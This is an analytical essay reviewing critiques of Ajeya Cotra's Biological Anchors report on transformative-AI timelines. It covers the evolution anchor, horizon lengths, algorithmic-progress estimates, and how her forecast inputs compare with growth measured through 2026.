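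Alexander was also uneasy about how closely the estimates agreed. Four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. The median forecast was 2052 on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2062 in a survey of 352 AI experts. The estimates might all be close to the truth or all share the same bias.

Cotra could have arrived at 2050 without being biased, because her trends are so fast that large differences in the computation required become small differences in the date. The median requirement for the long-horizon anchor is ten million times that for the short-horizon anchor, but the two become affordable less than thirty years apart. Almost any requirement in that range gives a date that sounds reasonable, so the agreement among her anchors is not much evidence that 2050 is right.

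Commenters disagreed about how much the law mattered to Yudkowsky's case. Kokotajlo thought it was central, because it would show that forecasters choose their inputs to reach a comfortable answer. Adam Shimi replied that nothing else in the essay would change if nobody had ever predicted AI in thirty years, and that Yudkowsky had used the law mainly to make fun of the report. Shimi seems to be right. Karnofsky's median was forty years away, and he knew several people who had used the report and got fifteen years or less. It is reasonable to suspect that people adjust their inputs to suit their intuitions, but the law has too many exceptions to add much support for that suspicion.

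### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky's main complaint was that most of the essay attacks assumptions Cotra had not made, such as that developers would build transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Her figures could still serve as a rough upper limit if developers found methods that needed less computation. He found only one passage in which Yudkowsky addressed this, the one about GPT leveling off. Karnofsky did not think GPT exactly as it was would be enough either, but he thought something fairly similar probably would be, with decades of further work. The two did disagree on this point, but Yudkowsky gave it only a few lines.

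In a comment on the *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Shimi said he thought Karnofsky had missed the point. Evolution and human researchers look for intelligent designs in very different ways, so the computation used in one search can't be used to predict the computation needed for the other without first showing that the two are connected. Shimi thought Karnofsky had simply assumed this connection. Karnofsky answered that the comparison with evolution was a minor part of the report and served mostly as an upper limit. He could guess that people would need no more computation than evolution did, even if they searched very differently. He accepted that this took some guesswork and would not persuade someone who did not share his intuitions.

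Cannell thought the burden of proof might lie with Yudkowsky, because researchers know about brains and copy ideas from them, so their search is not independent of evolution's. Shimi replied that borrowing ideas from a finished brain is still nothing like evolving one.

The comparison can support an upper limit more easily than a central estimate. Suppose a stranger with no map takes five hours to cross a city on foot. It is reasonable to guess that a driver with a map will take no more than five hours, even though driving is nothing like walking. But the walk gives very little idea of whether the drive will take twenty minutes or two hours. An upper limit only requires a reason to think the second traveler will do at least as well as the first, while a central estimate requires some idea of how much better.

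Karnofsky was defending an upper limit, and his reply to Shimi is adequate for that purpose, provided that researchers can build transformative AI at all. But Cotra had presented her median as a rough central estimate. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to that estimate, because none of the replies showed how closely the computation in the first transformative AI should match the computation in a brain.

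Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's wide range of uncertainty did not solve the problem, because averaging several answers to the wrong question still gives an answer to the wrong question. He also thought readers would trust a report more if it was long and full of alternative calculations and caveats. His OpenPhil character introduces Cotra's work as a "Very Serious report". Karnofsky found this misleading because Open Philanthropy had released the report as a draft and had never promoted it as anything more.

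Despite their dispute, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were close on one point. Karnofsky wrote that the report gave no positive reason to change their minds to people who expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology. Yudkowsky had spent much of his essay trying to get Humbali to accept this. Karnofsky's remaining case against early dates was that he had not heard strong arguments for them, and that people who predict something so dramatic should have to provide some.

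One commenter argued that the burden of proof is reversed for practical decisions, because people who prepare for an early date will be in a better position later even if they are wrong, while people who wait for proof may run out of time. Karnofsky agreed and said he often acted as though only 10 to 15 years were left.

Alexander ended his review by saying that the report had changed his mind only slightly. Metaculus and the expert survey had already led him to expect AI around the middle of the century, close to the report's median of 2052. He found it harder to decide whether to move toward the view of Yudkowsky, who refused to name a year because he thought doing so was bad for people's thinking. Yudkowsky said only that he behaved like someone whose median was well before 2050. Alexander compared this to a black box with "EARLY" scrawled on it, and could not see what he would do differently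 if he believed it.

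## Doubts about current architectures and the evolution estimate

Most of Cotra's critics argued for earlier dates, but Jennifer Lin gave reasons to think Cotra's dates might be much too early. Lin wrote *A review of the Bio Anchors report* in April 2022, and it later won a prize in the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest. The judges highlighted two of her arguments. The first was that the neural network architectures of 2022 might never reach general intelligence, however large developers made them. The second was that nobody can describe a set of algorithms that both contains a solution and is small enough to search with the computation available.

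Cotra thought researchers using 2020 methods could probably train a transformative model within a few years if they had some amount of computation between that of a human lifetime and that of evolution. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt quote her acknowledging that her forecasting model would not be useful to anyone who thought this unlikely. Lin thought this assumption was about as likely as not to be true.

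### Whether current architectures can scale

One of Cotra's reasons for optimism was the universal approximation theorem, a proof that a big enough neural network can approximate almost any mathematical function to any desired accuracy. Lin did not think this was evidence that deep learning would lead to TAI, since a network may be able to represent a solution that training never finds.

Her example was the feedforward network, a simple kind in which information passes once from input to output. She argued that, in practice, training one is roughly like fitting a linear model, in that the network finds useful features in the data and adds them up with different weights. This is a big improvement on older methods, whose designers had to choose the features by hand, but it doesn't allow for memory. For instance, a network trained only on sums below 100 will get 99 + 1 wrong because none of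 its training answers had a third digit.

A reader objected that other architectures, such as recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, behave very differently. Lin agreed that she had not shown those architectures would fail. She had wanted to illustrate how someone could argue for a limit on an architecture, given a good enough theory of how it learns.

The addition example looks weaker now. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* describes a way to make transformers, the architecture behind most language models, much better at adding numbers longer than those in their training data. Developers have also found ways to let a model do more computation while it works on an answer. Astral Codex Ten dates this change to around 2024 and does not consider it a new paradigm. These advances make an early plateau less likely than it seemed in 2022, though they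 don't prove that current architectures can reach TAI.

### Why evolution may not be an upper limit

Karnofsky uses evolution's total computation as an upper limit because he assumes that researchers with that much computation should do at least as well as evolution did.

Lin's second argument exposes a gap in this reasoning. If someone finds a buried coin after digging a thousand holes in a field, a second person can expect to find another with the same number of holes only if they know which field to dig in. In the wrong field they will never find one, and if they have to search the whole county, a thousand holes won't be nearly enough. Evolution's computation is like the number of holes, and developers who matched it would still need to know where to search.

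According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, Lin thought that a rerun of evolution would need a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs like the one evolution explored, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the environment, in addition to the computation for the brains themselves. She did not expect the environment to be a technical obstacle, given the state of virtual reality, though running it might take a large share of the computation.

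The brain designs were a bigger problem. Lin wrote that evolution's range of designs seemed much larger than that of 2020 algorithms, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". Brains have complicated wiring that carries signals both forward and backward. Their activity seems to follow more complicated rules than a neural network's, and their structure can change over a lifetime.

Lin suggested estimating the size of this range and then the computation needed to search it, with an exhaustive search as the upper limit. The computation for an exhaustive search grows quickly with the number of design choices. If testing one brain takes a lifetime's computation, or 1e24 FLOP, then 1e41 FLOP is enough to test 1e17 brains, which covers every combination of 56 yes-or-no choices but not of 57. By comparison, the human genome contains about six billion bits. Evolution never had to try every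 combination because it could build on animals that already worked. Developers would likewise have to arrange their search so that small changes led toward intelligence.

The reader who had brought up recurrent networks thought Lin was asking for too much. This reader expected developers to skip most of evolution, use simple digital creatures and set challenges that reward intelligence, rather than simulate brains and bodies literally. The reader also pointed out that anyone who could specify a working design would soon be running it, so it makes no sense to wait for one before making a forecast. The reader may well be right about what developers will do, but this argument relies on a guess that people will find a better method, rather than on the claim that evolution's computation is enough, and skeptics have no reason to accept that guess.

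### A dispute about priors

Kokotajlo called Lin's review important but disagreed with it. In his comment on *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, he said the dispute was about "special sauce", an architecture in the brain that lies outside the range of current algorithms. An attempt to imitate evolution might miss it even with 1e44 FLOP. He thought that Lin gave this possibility about 50% and Cotra 10%, and he considered his own 5% generous. He could not see how anyone familiar with the history of AI could take it seriously, but he accepted that the three of them had different intuitions.

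Lin agreed with this description and replied that uncertainty about the special sauce might dominate the debate over timelines, since people who expect a lot of it have little reason to be persuaded by Cotra's calculation. She wanted more work on estimating it.

The choice of prior makes a large difference. The table below changes only the chance that none of the anchors is enough, and scales the rest of Cotra's distribution to fit.

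| Chance that no anchor is enough | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Kokotajlo) | 50% | 82% | 2050 |
| 10% (Cotra) | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| 25% | 39% | 65% | About 2065 |
| 50% (Lin) | 26% | 43% | After 2100 |

The last row overstates the effect, because it keeps Cotra's assumption that TAI won't arrive this century if all the anchors fail. Lin expected TAI to come from something more efficient than deep learning, and thought the breakthroughs might take much longer than 30 years. If she gave them a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, her total probability of TAI by then would be 68%.

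Cotra had thought this probability could defensibly be as high as 25%, but she could not see how someone would defend 50% or more. Her main evidence was that machine learning had matched some evolved abilities with little computation. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than all the nervous systems alive at one time perform in a second. If AI were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should therefore have been about as capable as a tiny jellyfish.

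This is good evidence that evolution wasted a lot of computation. It also counts somewhat against Lin, because researchers who knew little about how brains work still chose architectures that could recognize objects and play StarCraft. But Lin's doubt was about abilities that machines did not yet have, so success at easier ones can only partly resolve it.

### The cost of simulating a world

Other critics accepted that a rerun of evolution would work but questioned how much computation it would take. Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2022) pointed out that neurons respond to an animal's surroundings, so developers would have to simulate those too. Even a program that learns Go, for example, needs a simulated board.

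Sempere was unsure how detailed the simulated world would have to be. His suggestions ranged from the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5e11 FLOP per second, to a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere, which might be far beyond existing supercomputers. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the Minecraft hardware for a billion years would take 5e27 FLOP, and running one atmospheric simulator for as long would take 4e29. Adding either figure to 1e41 makes almost no difference. However, a single Minecraft world is hardly enough for the 1e21 worms that Cotra assumed were alive at any moment.

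In the EA Forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, a commenter instead considered spreading 4e24 FLOP per second for the environment over the Earth's surface. This would be negligible next to the 1e25 FLOP per second used by the nervous systems. It would provide nearly 1e12 FLOP per second for every square of 10 by 10 meters, about as much as a high-end graphics card, and the commenter thought that was probably enough. Giving every worm its own graphics card would take about seven orders of magnitude more compute than Cotra's total, but the commenter doubted that the worms mattered much.

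Sempere replied that creatures and objects would have to move between squares, and that keeping the world consistent would take memory. Someone else raised the more serious objection that the computation needed to simulate an environment might not fall as fast as the computation needed to train a network. With Cotra's full allowance for better algorithms, the brains would eventually take only 1e36 FLOP. If the environment takes 4e40 FLOP and never becomes more efficient, then by 2100 it will take 40,000 times as much computation as the brains. The environment would go from a negligible share of the computation to nearly all of it, and the total would be about 80,000 times more than a developer could afford.

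Cotra had considered this in a passage that a commenter quoted. She wrote that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and that she saw no reason for the computation needed for environments to grow faster than the computation needed for models. One of Sempere's readers similarly suggested that the evolution anchor might mean playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Cotra also knew that she might have underestimated evolution's total computation, for example by leaving out the DNA of early animals with few neurons, but that developers could improve on evolution by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability. She treated the two as roughly cancelling out and admitted that this was a "fudge".

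The largest estimate came from a blogger called Meandering Moose, who wanted to simulate every molecule. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the calculation as ten billion people with 1e28 atoms each, multiplied by a million to include other life and the environment, and run for 1e16 seconds. At one FLOP per atom per second, the total is 1e60 FLOP. They think one FLOP per atom per second is far too low and the factor of a million is arbitrary.

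They had planned to settle Sempere's question themselves, but gave up after about 15 hours of trying to define the simplest world that could produce intelligence. They realized that using a smaller world with fewer animals would mean guessing what evolution might have taken instead of estimating what it did take, and the anchor had seemed attractive because it avoided such guesses.

### Whether Earth was unusually lucky

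Ege Erdil asked whether general intelligence might look easier to evolve than it was. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he imagined evolution running on many planets and producing general intelligence on only a few. Only the inhabitants of those few planets can ask how hard it was, so they will tend to underestimate the difficulty. If the chance of success on a planet like Earth was 1 in 1e20, a simple multiplication to correct for this would raise the anchor from 1e41 to 1e61 FLOP.

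A commenter replied that running many searches side by side and keeping the best one is much less useful than running a single search for longer. Erdil then used a model by the economist Robin Hanson to estimate how much less. In Hanson's model, intelligent life has to get through N "hard steps", each of which usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable. As long as the available time T is short, the chance of completing them all is:

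P ∝ T^N

With ten hard steps, doubling the time makes success about a thousand times more likely. Erdil put the chance of success on one planet at roughly 1e-20 over ten billion years. Raising that to about even odds takes 20/N orders of magnitude more time, where N is the number of hard steps. The correction is 20 orders of magnitude with one hard step, 10 with two, and 2 with the ten that Erdil used. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimated about six steps, which implies a correction of 3.3 orders of magnitude, and that Erdil expected the correction to be no more than 6.

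The correction may be unnecessary. Hanson's model predicts that hard steps will look evenly spaced in a planet's history, with hundreds of millions of years between them. Apes became humans in about ten million years, which is too fast for a hard step. Erdil was not sure that general intelligence depends mostly on what happened in that period, but if it does, luck played little part in its evolution. Even if a correction is needed, his is probably too large, because some of the hard steps may have come before the first neurons, and Cotra's anchor starts with animals that already had them.

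### Why two figures are in use

Astral Codex Ten gives the evolution anchor as 1e45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure of 1e41. Her adjustments don't explain the difference, because they widened the distribution without moving its center.

The higher number matches one that Erdil calculated from the Earth's energy supply. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps:

- The Earth receives about 4e24 joules a year from the Sun and radiates it back into space.
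- Erasing one bit of information takes at least 3e-23 joules at 3 degrees above absolute zero, a physical minimum known as the Landauer limit. The Earth's energy would therefore allow at most 1e47 erasures a year.
- Erdil took off 2 to 3 orders of magnitude because one FLOP requires many erasures, 4 to 5 because real systems are far less efficient than the limit, 2 to 3 because most of the energy does nothing for evolution, and 2 because the Earth's surface is about a hundred times hotter than he had assumed.
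- This leaves roughly 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

The ends of Erdil's ranges give estimates from 1e43 to 1e46. He wanted a number that was safely too high, whereas Cotra wanted a best guess.

Astral Codex Ten does not explain where 1e45 comes from. It describes the anchor as the computation in all animal brains and mentions the nematodes, which fits Cotra's method and not Erdil's. The figure is most likely a mistake. The essay also counts five anchors, where Cotra had six. Using 1e45 does not affect the essay's argument that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

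Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on Erdil's estimate by assuming that evolution turned energy into computation as efficiently as a human brain or a human body does. They got upper limits of 6e40 and 2e40 FLOP respectively, and recommended the second, which is slightly below Cotra's figure. A brain does 1e15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, so at that efficiency a billion years of sunlight would be enough for about 2e47 FLOP. Getting 6e40 also requires that only about one part in three million of that energy went into computation. That may be realistic, since very little sunlight ends up powering an animal's brain, but it makes the result much less certain than the term "upper limit" suggests. Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work as an unpolished draft after about two months of part-time research.

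### How far the corrections move the forecast

The evolution anchor has a weight of only 10%, and even its full weight does not count toward Cotra's median. Her trends leave the anchor's central estimate about 3.6 orders of magnitude out of reach in 2052. She used a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, so if the distribution is roughly a bell curve, there is a 24% chance that evolution's method is affordable by then. The anchor therefore supplies about 2.4 of the 50 percentage points that make 2052 the median. Around that date the forecast rises by about 1.5 points a year, which gives the following rough results:

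| Correction | Evolution anchor (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude | Effect on median | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1e41 | 0 | None | 78% |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's upper limit | 2e40 | −0.7 | A few months earlier | 79% |
| One Minecraft world or atmosphere | 1e41 | 0 | None | 78% |
| Erdil's energy estimate | 1e45 | +4 | About 1 year later | 75% |
| Observer selection | 1e41 to 1e47 | 0 to +6 | Up to 1.5 years later | 74% to 78% |
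| A graphics card for every worm | 1e48 | +7 | About 1.5 years later | 74% |
| Simulating every molecule | 1e60 | +19 | Less than 2 years later | 73% |

Hobbhahn thought evolution's methods were so inefficient that the evolution anchor should get a weight of only 3%. If the other anchors share the 7% taken from it, the median moves a little under two years earlier. Sempere also expected his criticism to have a small effect, and suggested that most readers change their views by 0.1% to 10%.

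Lin's argument has a much larger effect because it concerns the chance that as much computation as evolution used would be enough at all, and changing the anchor's size cannot make up for a failed search.

The size does matter to people who use evolution as a limit on the date. In the discussion of *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, the commenter who had divided up the Earth was surprised that anyone did so, having assumed that everyone treated it as a loose limit on the computation required. In that case, six more orders of magnitude would hardly matter. Another reader pointed out that Karnofsky had emphasized it as an upper bound. Sempere had found the anchor a particularly forceful argument for TAI this century, one that might persuade people skeptical of everything else.

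Even one order of magnitude is a serious problem for that purpose. In Cotra's model, the price of computation stops falling in about 2072, and the largest budget then grows only as fast as the economy. At 3% a year, the budget takes 78 years to grow tenfold. The evolution median becomes affordable in about 2125 on her figures, so one more order of magnitude would delay it until after 2200, and Erdil's 1e45 until after 2400. The commenter conceded that the computation needed to simulate environments might push back the date in such a forecast by decades or even centuries, and thought that people should stop making forecasts that way.

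A few people use the limit in a third way, by spreading their probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between current training runs and evolution. Raising the limit from 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP then moves the midpoint from 1e32 to 1e35 FLOP, which delays TAI by about eight years on Cotra's trends. During the debate over Yudkowsky's essay, one critic asked why knowing a method that needs an enormous amount of computation should give anyone a 50% chance of finding one that needs only the square root of the extra computation. A defender replied that spreading probability this way was a reasonable first guess for someone who knew nothing else about the problem.

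## Which inputs decided the result, and how they turned out

Corrections to the evolution anchor move Cotra's median by two years at most. In the 2022 post *On bio anchors*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that her elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that computers would keep getting cheaper for decades. If they do, somebody will eventually have enough computation to build AI, even with a method as wasteful as rerunning evolution.

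To show this, nostalgebraist varied how far the price of computation falls. Cotra's full forecast gives a 78% chance of TAI by 2100. If the price stops falling after a drop of about 860-fold, the chance is 52%, and if it never falls, the chance is still 34%. Each tenfold drop in price adds about six percentage points, as expected from a model that spreads its probability over roughly 20 orders of magnitude.

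Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, never fully understood the objection. He wrote that the model does assume hardware keeps improving, but that it also assumes no meteor hits the Earth, and that it is useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. The meteor is a poor comparison because nobody disputes that assumption, while Barnett and others had specific reasons to doubt the price forecast. A better reply is that Cotra's median depends much less on prices than her figure for 2100 does.

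AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP to train, and the median requirement for the medium-horizon anchor is 3e34. Developers therefore have 11.5 orders of magnitude to make up, and on Cotra's inputs they do so by about 2043:

| Input | Change by 2043 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for the largest run | From $1 million to about $450 billion | 5.7 |
| Price of computation | About 600 times cheaper | 2.8 |
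| Algorithms | 1,000 times more efficient | 3.0 |

In the report's forecast, cheaper hardware supplies only a quarter of the growth in effective computing power up to mid-century, and bigger budgets supply half. By then budgets and algorithms have both reached their ceilings, so almost all later growth has to come from falling hardware prices. Nostalgebraist's claim that the forecast depends on hardware prices is therefore right for the end of the century but less so for the middle.

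In the same post, Nostalgebraist also objected, almost as an aside, that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". She had written that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", and Nostalgebraist praised her for admitting this. She had based her forecast of that progress mainly on one paper about image recognition.

### One study of image recognition

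In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared later designs with AlexNet, the program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. They measured how much computation each design needed in training to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They calculated this by multiplying the operations per training image by the number of images processed before the network reached that accuracy. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

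The figure depends somewhat on how long AlexNet's designers trained it. The model reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

Cotra slowed this to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years, mainly because researchers cannot yet tune their methods directly for a transformative task. She also said a transformative model might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She saw "massive room for judgment" in choosing the rate, and expected some readers to prefer a faster one than the paper's.

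The paper itself contained reasons to do so. Hernandez and Brown had made smaller comparisons on other tasks, and translation had improved much faster than image recognition:

| Task | Reduction in computation | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, to AlexNet's accuracy | 44-fold | 7 years | 16 months |
| ImageNet, to the accuracy of ResNet, a later and better program | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
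| Translation, to the level of the Seq2Seq model | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation, to the level of Google's GNMT model | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |

They also believed that their method underestimated progress, because it counts only the savings made after a program first does a task. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo used, a saving their method leaves out. But they had data on only a few tasks, all with heavy investment and obvious progress, and they thought some kinds of reasoning might have benefited much less.

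Later studies with more data found faster progress. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* analyzed a hundred computer vision models and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the computing budget every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. A reader in the paper's LessWrong discussion cited a 2024 paper on language models by some of the same researchers, which found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or nearly threefold progress a year, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Cotra's fastest rate, a halving every 24 months, is barely inside the first interval and well outside the second.

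Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already made the easy improvements, while frontier AI had much more room to improve. The comparison with ResNet gives this little support, because ResNet was a harder target on the same photographs and the rate of improvement was almost the same. Both targets were old by 2020, so this is not a strong test, but the larger difference in the paper is between images and language.

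Most of Cotra's error came from relying on the image result, a halving every 16 months, which is growth of about 1.7x a year. She lowered this to about 1.3x, while later measurements point to about 3x. On a logarithmic scale, the right scale for compound growth, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the shortfall.

### Forecast and measured growth

By 2025 people could check all the trends. Astral Codex Ten relies on a comparison it credits to John Crox, who put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's extended version of Cotra's model. This comparison appears to be *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), although the two sources give slightly different totals. The table compares their figures with Cotra's rates for the years after 2025.

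| Yearly growth | Cotra | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4x | About 2.5x |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3x | 1.3x to 1.6x |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Included in the next row |
| Raw computation | 1.9x | 3.6x to 5x |
| Algorithms | 1.3x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 2.4x | 10.7x to 12x |

Longer training runs matter because they get more computation out of the same chips. The price forecast held up best. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives growth of 1.32x a year in both Cotra's report and Epoch AI's data.

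Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year. This is almost certainly a slip, because the same essay gives 3.6x as the measured growth in raw computation. Cotra's factors multiply to about 2.4x, and *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* gives about 2.5x for Davidson's original model. Cotra's forecast was therefore further off than the essay implies.

On Cotra's inputs, the largest training run of 2025 is about seven orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon median, after allowing for better algorithms. The time needed to close a gap that size is:

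years = 7 / log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Growth rates used | Effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4x a year | 18 |
| Cotra's, with the 16-month halving time | 3.1x | 14 |
| Cotra's, with measured raw computation | 4.7x | 10 |
| Cotra's, with measured algorithmic progress | 5.6x | 9 |
| All measured | 10.7x | 7 |

The first row gives 2043, the date from the earlier example, and the last gives 2032. Alexander attributed most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress and thought that correcting it alone would have made the forecast very close. By this calculation, correcting only the estimate of raw computation would have helped almost as much.

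He judged Cotra's spending forecast more kindly, which was reasonable for the level of spending in 2025. She had expected spending on the largest training run to jump to $1 billion, enough for about 4e26 FLOP. A comment on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train. In a footnote written by the AI model Claude, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* puts that model's training compute at more than 1e26 FLOP. Both figures are within a factor of about four of hers, much closer than superforecasters came.

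Cotra's spending forecast looks too low only because she expected growth to slow sharply after 2025, which may still happen. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* argues that raw computation can grow at its current pace only until around 2030, after which each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for the next generation of models. In its central scenario, growth falls from about 4x a year to 2.5x by 2030. Cotra's rate could therefore prove less wrong over a longer period than it was in the first five years of her forecast.

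### The cap on algorithmic progress

These calculations and Alexander's retrospective both leave out one of Cotra's inputs, a cap on the total improvement in algorithms. For the medium-horizon anchor, the cap was a thousandfold. At 3x a year, algorithms improve that much in a little over six years, so in her model algorithmic progress since September 2020 would have stopped at about the end of 2026. Developers would then have had to wait for larger budgets and cheaper chips, which on her other trends would still have taken until 2043. The short- and long-horizon medians would hardly have moved either.

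Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress therefore brings Cotra's median close to current forecasts only if the cap on total algorithmic progress also rises. In the table's 5.6x row, algorithms have improved roughly 100,000-fold since 2020 by the time the gap closes, about 100 times more than the cap allows.

If Cotra had varied the rate of algorithmic progress and left the cap alone, her odds for the next ten years would have changed somewhat and her median very little. To see that algorithmic progress was crucial, she would have had to question the cap too, which was even harder to estimate than the rate. This complicates Alexander's lesson that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial if she had used distributions for the trends, as Hobbhahn later recommended.

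The cap now looks too low if the progress that researchers measured on language models also applies to a transformative task. Cotra doubted that it would, and the newer studies do not settle the question because they also measure progress on tasks that researchers can optimize directly.

### The amount needed at the start

Even with the right trends, the model would have needed a good estimate of the computation required. Alexander reports that Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, the measured growth rates account for only about half of the change. They move full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The other half comes from a lower requirement:

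- Davidson's model had assumed that full automation would take 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, a figure he had drawn mostly from Cotra's work.
- The update assumes that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In tests by the research group METR, such systems had matched human researchers who had about four hours for a task.
- Davidson had estimated that going from 1% automation to 100% would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute.
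- The 2024 systems had used roughly 1e27 effective FLOP, which puts full automation at about 2e32, nearly four orders of magnitude below the original figure.

The lower requirement alone moves the date to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. The 2030 figure is an average that allows for slower scenarios. The 2.5% is a guess, which the update calls "hard to ground empirically" and varies from 1% to 10%.

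This method starts from what AI can already do and estimates the remaining gap. It relies much less on biology, although Davidson had used comparisons of animal brains as one of seven considerations when he estimated the gap. The 2030 date is therefore weak evidence that Cotra's anchors were sound and only her trends were wrong.

In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a further problem that David Schneider-Joseph had pointed out with Cotra's starting point. She had estimated that human designs were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and they would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

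This is a serious problem for a model in which algorithms improve every year. If the same comparisons are equally valid for 2000 and 2020, they cannot show which year's algorithms need ten times the brain's computation. Getting the year wrong by 20 changes the requirement by a factor of about 200 at Cotra's rate of 1.3x a year, and by a factor of more than three billion at 3x a year. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this point. Shah had come close to it two months earlier in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, when he suggested checking whether the gap between human and natural designs was the same in 1950 or 2000. He saw a constant gap as support for Cotra's rule, but a constant gap makes the rule useless for dating algorithms.

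### Horizon lengths after five years

Alexander also thought experience had narrowed the range of plausible horizon lengths. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person and tests whether an AI system can complete it. In February 2026, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that AI was moving through tasks that take people hours and was about to reach those that take a day. Since AI could already do most tasks that take seconds and was not yet transformative, he considered the short-horizon anchor "ruled out". He also thought horizons of years were unlikely, because people can split most projects into parts that take less than a year.

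However, METR's measure differs from Cotra's horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs in training before it gets feedback. A language model that has learned mainly by predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second, even if it can complete a task that takes a person all afternoon. METR's results therefore don't count against the short-horizon anchor, and they fit Cotra's suggestion that skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. By late 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

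The measured growth rates do not rule the anchor out either. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020, GPT-4.5's training run was equivalent to about 2e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If this effective compute grows 10.7x a year, it would reach the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP in 2027 or 2028 and the medium-horizon median in about 2031.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, the requirement will have been close to the short-horizon estimate, to which Cotra gave a 20% weight. Alexander's range for current forecasts, the late 2020s to the 2040s, is already mostly later than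 theirs.

The same update makes another of his remarks look dated. In February he wrote that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have an effect. By November, the forecasters' main evidence for their earlier dates was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Other evidence was mixed. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

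AI self-improvement matters more for the years ahead. When Davidson added it to Cotra's model in 2023, the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043. It doesn't help explain why effective compute grew faster than Cotra expected between 2020 and 2025, when AI was doing much less of the work.

### Whether a new way of building AI arrived

Yudkowsky had expected new methods to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander found only two sharp changes of trend in the history of AI. Cotra had already accounted for the first, which came around 2010, when training runs began to grow much faster. The second came around 2024, when developers began to use much more test-time compute, the computation a model does while it works on an answer. Alexander thought this change was too small to count as a new paradigm or to explain much of the error in Cotra's model, which spans a dozen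 orders of magnitude.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that letting models work for longer on each question was exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each main GPT model up to GPT-4 had taken about 100 times as much computation to train as the one before. GPT-5 took perhaps 5e25 FLOP, only two and a half times GPT-4's total, yet it was much more capable. Developers used to improve a model mainly by making it bigger and training it for longer. Once they could also improve its answers by giving it more time, the size of the training run, which Cotra's model was built to forecast, became a less reliable guide to what AI could do.

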